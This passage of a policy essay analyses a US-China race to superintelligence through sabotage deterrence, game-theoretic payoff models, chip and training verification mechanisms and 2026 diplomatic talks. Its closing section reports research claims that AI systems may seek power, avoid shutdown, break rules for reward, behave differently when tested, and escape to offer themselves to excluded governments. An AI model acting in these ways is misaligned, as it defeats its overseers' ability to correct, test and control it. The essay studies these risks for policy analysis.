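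Delaney also puts the third claim, that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war, at 60 per cent. Most Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. A Chinese government frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI too, which would make a deal easier. But hawks might find backing down humiliating, and Washington might think China was bluffing, since China did little after many of its past "final warnings".

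Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. On the same figures, the chance of the most dangerous failure, in which China attacks and the United States refuses to stop, is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 per cent. These are one researcher's guesses, but anyone who thinks sabotage could keep the peace should also consider how often it would lead to conflict.

If the United States and China deterred each other by threatening sabotage, they would also find it harder to shut out other countries. Delaney points out that people who favour this kind of deterrence should not want the best possible security at AI companies, because a rival that can't see into a laboratory or hack it may have to bomb it. But to shut out other countries, the leaders need security good enough to stop anyone from stealing the weights. An American laboratory would therefore need security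 that Chinese intelligence could get through but no other country's could.

### When restraint is stable

The two countries might also hold back because each thinks racing is too dangerous. Game theorists disagree about how hard this would be. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race.

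Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They accept the usual case for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states want above all to survive. But they argue that winning might be little better than losing, because an AI that powerful would give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, would be disastrous if it escaped, and would let the few people who controlled it overthrow their own country's democracy.

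In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that puts the chance of its rival holding back at *p* should then hold back too if

10p ≥ 2p + 1 × (1 − p)

which means a *p* of at least one in nine. Even poor inspections could give that much confidence. But the result depends heavily on the 2. If racing alone were worth 9, each country would need to be 50 per cent sure of the other, and if it were worth more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough.

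*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, shows what determines which of the two games the countries are in. In its model, exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff of *A*, while the other receives *B*. Each country chooses a normal pace or a faster one that neglects safety, without knowing the other's choice. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI first. If only one speeds up, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either speeds up, both suffer a loss *c*, which covers accidents, misuse and war.

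A country that speeds up alone raises its expected payoff, before that cost, by

g = (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if *g* is greater than *c*, and mutual restraint is stable if *c* is greater. The table uses the invented values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so *g* is 2.

| What the two countries do | Payoff | If the danger is small (c = 1) | If the danger is large (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
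| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 | 6 |
| One races: the racer gets | 8 − c | 7 | 5 |
| One races: the other gets | 4 − c | 3 | 1 |
| Both race | 6 − c each | 5 | 3 |

When the danger is small, a country that races alone gets 7 instead of the 6 it would get if neither raced, so both race and each gets 5. When the danger is large, racing alone brings only 5, so neither has a reason to start. But a country that expects its rival to race should still race, because it would get 3 by racing and only 1 by holding back.

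A trust dilemma can still require a lot of trust. Under these payoffs, a country should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a *g*/*c* chance that its rival will too. With the larger danger in the table, that threshold is two in three, far higher than the one in nine in Katzke and Futerman's example.

Abraham and colleagues also model a longer race, in which AGI might arrive in any round and both countries earn money from ordinary AI until it does. Suppose the danger is large and each country keeps to the pace it first chose. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, restraint breaks down once racing brings in an extra 0.11 a year on the table's scale, compared with an extra 1 if the chance is 50 per cent. Ordinary profits can therefore be enough to keep a race going while AGI seems far away, even between countries that would fear how it ends.

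*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a gap in ability between the two countries and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In its model, a country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, while one that pauses to make its system safe has no such risk. Winning safely has a payoff of 1, and a loss of control reduces both countries' payoffs by *C*.

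If uncertainty is low and the winner takes everything, their formulas imply that two equally capable countries will both race when *C* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, it is stable for both to race or for both to pause, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. If uncertainty doubles, the first threshold falls to about 0.8. Better evidence that superintelligence is possible would reduce uncertainty and so make a pause harder to agree on, unless it also made the technology look more dangerous.

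A gap between the countries makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both behaved alike. It would then pause once *C* passed about 1.4, whatever the follower did, but the follower would keep racing until *C* reached about 3.6. American chip controls could therefore make China less willing to accept a pause, because racing might be its only chance to catch up.

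Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and new safety institutes to argue that governments are becoming more afraid of losing control. Most of this evidence comes from Western researchers and American voters, so it doesn't show how Trump or Xi would judge *C*. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

The RAND model and the one by Roussel and colleagues both end as soon as one country builds superintelligence. They help explain why two rivals might refrain from building it, but they don't cover the forecast's scenario, where both countries have it and must live with each other.

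### The dangers of the race itself

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) that a country that races could be overtaken by its rival, start a war or lose control of its AI. Only the risk of being overtaken is a reason to go faster. The risks of war and losing control belong in *c*.

They think war could come from misjudgement. Governments can't count AI the way they count missiles and planes, and tests of its abilities are often wrong. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems. Both could then go to war expecting to win. Taiwan adds to the risk of war, because the two countries might fight over it anyway and it produces most of the best chips.

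Rendall and colleagues are less sure that either country would start a war just to stop the other's AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power over data centres that look harmless would be extraordinary. They expect the risk to rise sharply if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself, which is also when a settlement would matter most.

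### What a bargain would have to verify

Neither government would take the other's word that it was holding back. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the two could check where chips are, whether anyone is using them for a large training run, and whether the model that inspectors test is the one in use.

| Check | How it would work | Main weakness |
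|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Inspectors count chips in data centres and install cameras | Misses chips that a country hides |
| Location reports | Chips answer signals from servers in known places | Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its answers |
| Repeating work | Inspectors rerun samples of what a data centre says it did | Both sides must trust one site with their secrets |
| Slow connections | Small groups of chips can exchange little data with other groups | Better methods may need less data |
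| Guard processors | A sealed device watches each chip's memory and work | Would take up to two years to design and test |

A location report works because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip replies to a server within two milliseconds, it can't be more than 300 kilometres away. That is precise enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia isn't in Beijing.

Slow connections between chips would hinder training a model more than running it, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates to its weights. A link slow enough to delay a thief copying the weights would also delay these exchanges, but it could still carry written answers to customers. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of about 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside.

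Inspections could begin at once if both governments agreed. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, most of the other checks still needed years of research. They suggest tracking chips from the factories onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because few factories make chips and a country could spread a training run over many small sites that would be hard to find.

The checks may also reveal too much. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose theory of nuclear collusion came up earlier, found that arms control usually fails because monitoring good enough to catch cheats also exposes military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence, because a project to build it would need the largest data centres and be separate from ordinary AI. That separation was more plausible in 2024. Today the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to the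 public, and the next commercial model could be the one that worries the Chinese government.

A limit on training would also leave a large gap. Slow connections are meant to let companies keep running models, which they could use as automated researchers. These models might find a way to reach the forbidden ability with a training run too small for inspectors to notice.

Limits on chips and training runs become less effective as methods improve, so the two governments might prefer to limit what AI can do. Each would then need to test the other's models. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a protected area of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's secrets from the other. This protected area could also confirm that the model being tested is the one in use. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a powerful state, and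 that tests may miss many important properties. Inspectors would also have to be sure that a company was not hiding a better model.

If both countries already had superintelligence, each would need to know what the other was doing with its system, and they couldn't learn that by counting chips. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of designing AI that refuses to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but perhaps extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

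Checking that other countries had been kept out would be easier, because that mostly means knowing where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart also note that export controls simplify verification by reducing the number of governments that have to take part. If the United States and China agreed on limits, they would therefore have a new reason to keep chips away from everyone else.

### What the two governments have agreed

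The talks have not come close to inspections. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). By September 24, officials had held a first AI dialogue, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

Xi was then in Washington for a state visit. According to China's account of the meeting, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

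On September 25 the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are almost identical, though the Chinese one uses "AI" where the American one uses "SI". The United States promised the next exchange by November, and China promised it in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

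None of this limits what either country may build, and the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The channel could still be useful if sabotage became common, because a government whose data centre had just failed could use it to ask whether the cause was an accident or an attack.

The September announcement includes no agreement to keep third countries from developing AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed at the summit that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon. The two governments can evidently agree in public to deny a dangerous technology to another country, even while they compete. The closest they came to this on AI was Xi's offer to prevent misuse together, which could one day justify restrictions on other countries'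 models.

### If the systems do not obey

Every bargain described so far assumes that each government controls its own AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch", taking the dominant position its owner wanted.

Developers train a system by rewarding what it does, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, and some of them could lead the system to act very differently once in use. Even a system with no hatred of people could have reason to seek power and avoid being switched off, since both would make almost any goal easier to achieve. Rendall and colleagues point to AI agents that have knowingly broken rules to obtain a reward. They add that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result, which also makes inspection harder.

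Hendrycks and colleagues consider the risk greatest when AI takes over all AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if progress sped up only tenfold, a decade's work would take a year, and people would struggle to follow it. They think anyone who ran this process at full speed would probably lose control. Other researchers are much less certain. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar, who concluded in a 2023 review that nobody can be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large threat to human survival or that it poses none.

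If both countries lost control of their AI systems, any settlement would be between the two systems. They might divide the world's resources, fight over them or combine. Neither Washington nor Beijing would have much to offer the systems. If only the American system escaped control, China would have to deal with it directly, and China's own system might be weaker.

The United States and China might also fail to keep other countries shut out. An escaped AI system could send copies of itself to governments with little to lose and offer to help them in return for protection, a possibility that Rendall and colleagues take from the researcher Lukas Gloor. The excluded countries would be the obvious ones to approach.

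This danger also gives the superpowers their best shared reason to stop everyone else from building superintelligence. A Brazilian superintelligence that escaped human control would threaten both Americans and Chinese, whichever country was ahead. If each developer had an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 65 per cent with ten developers and 19 per cent with two.

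But two governments that took such numbers seriously would hardly accept 19 per cent. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of more than 10 per cent rather than fall behind. If Washington and Beijing instead held each other to anything close to Compton's limit, they, like everyone else, would have to refrain from building superintelligence with today's methods of control.
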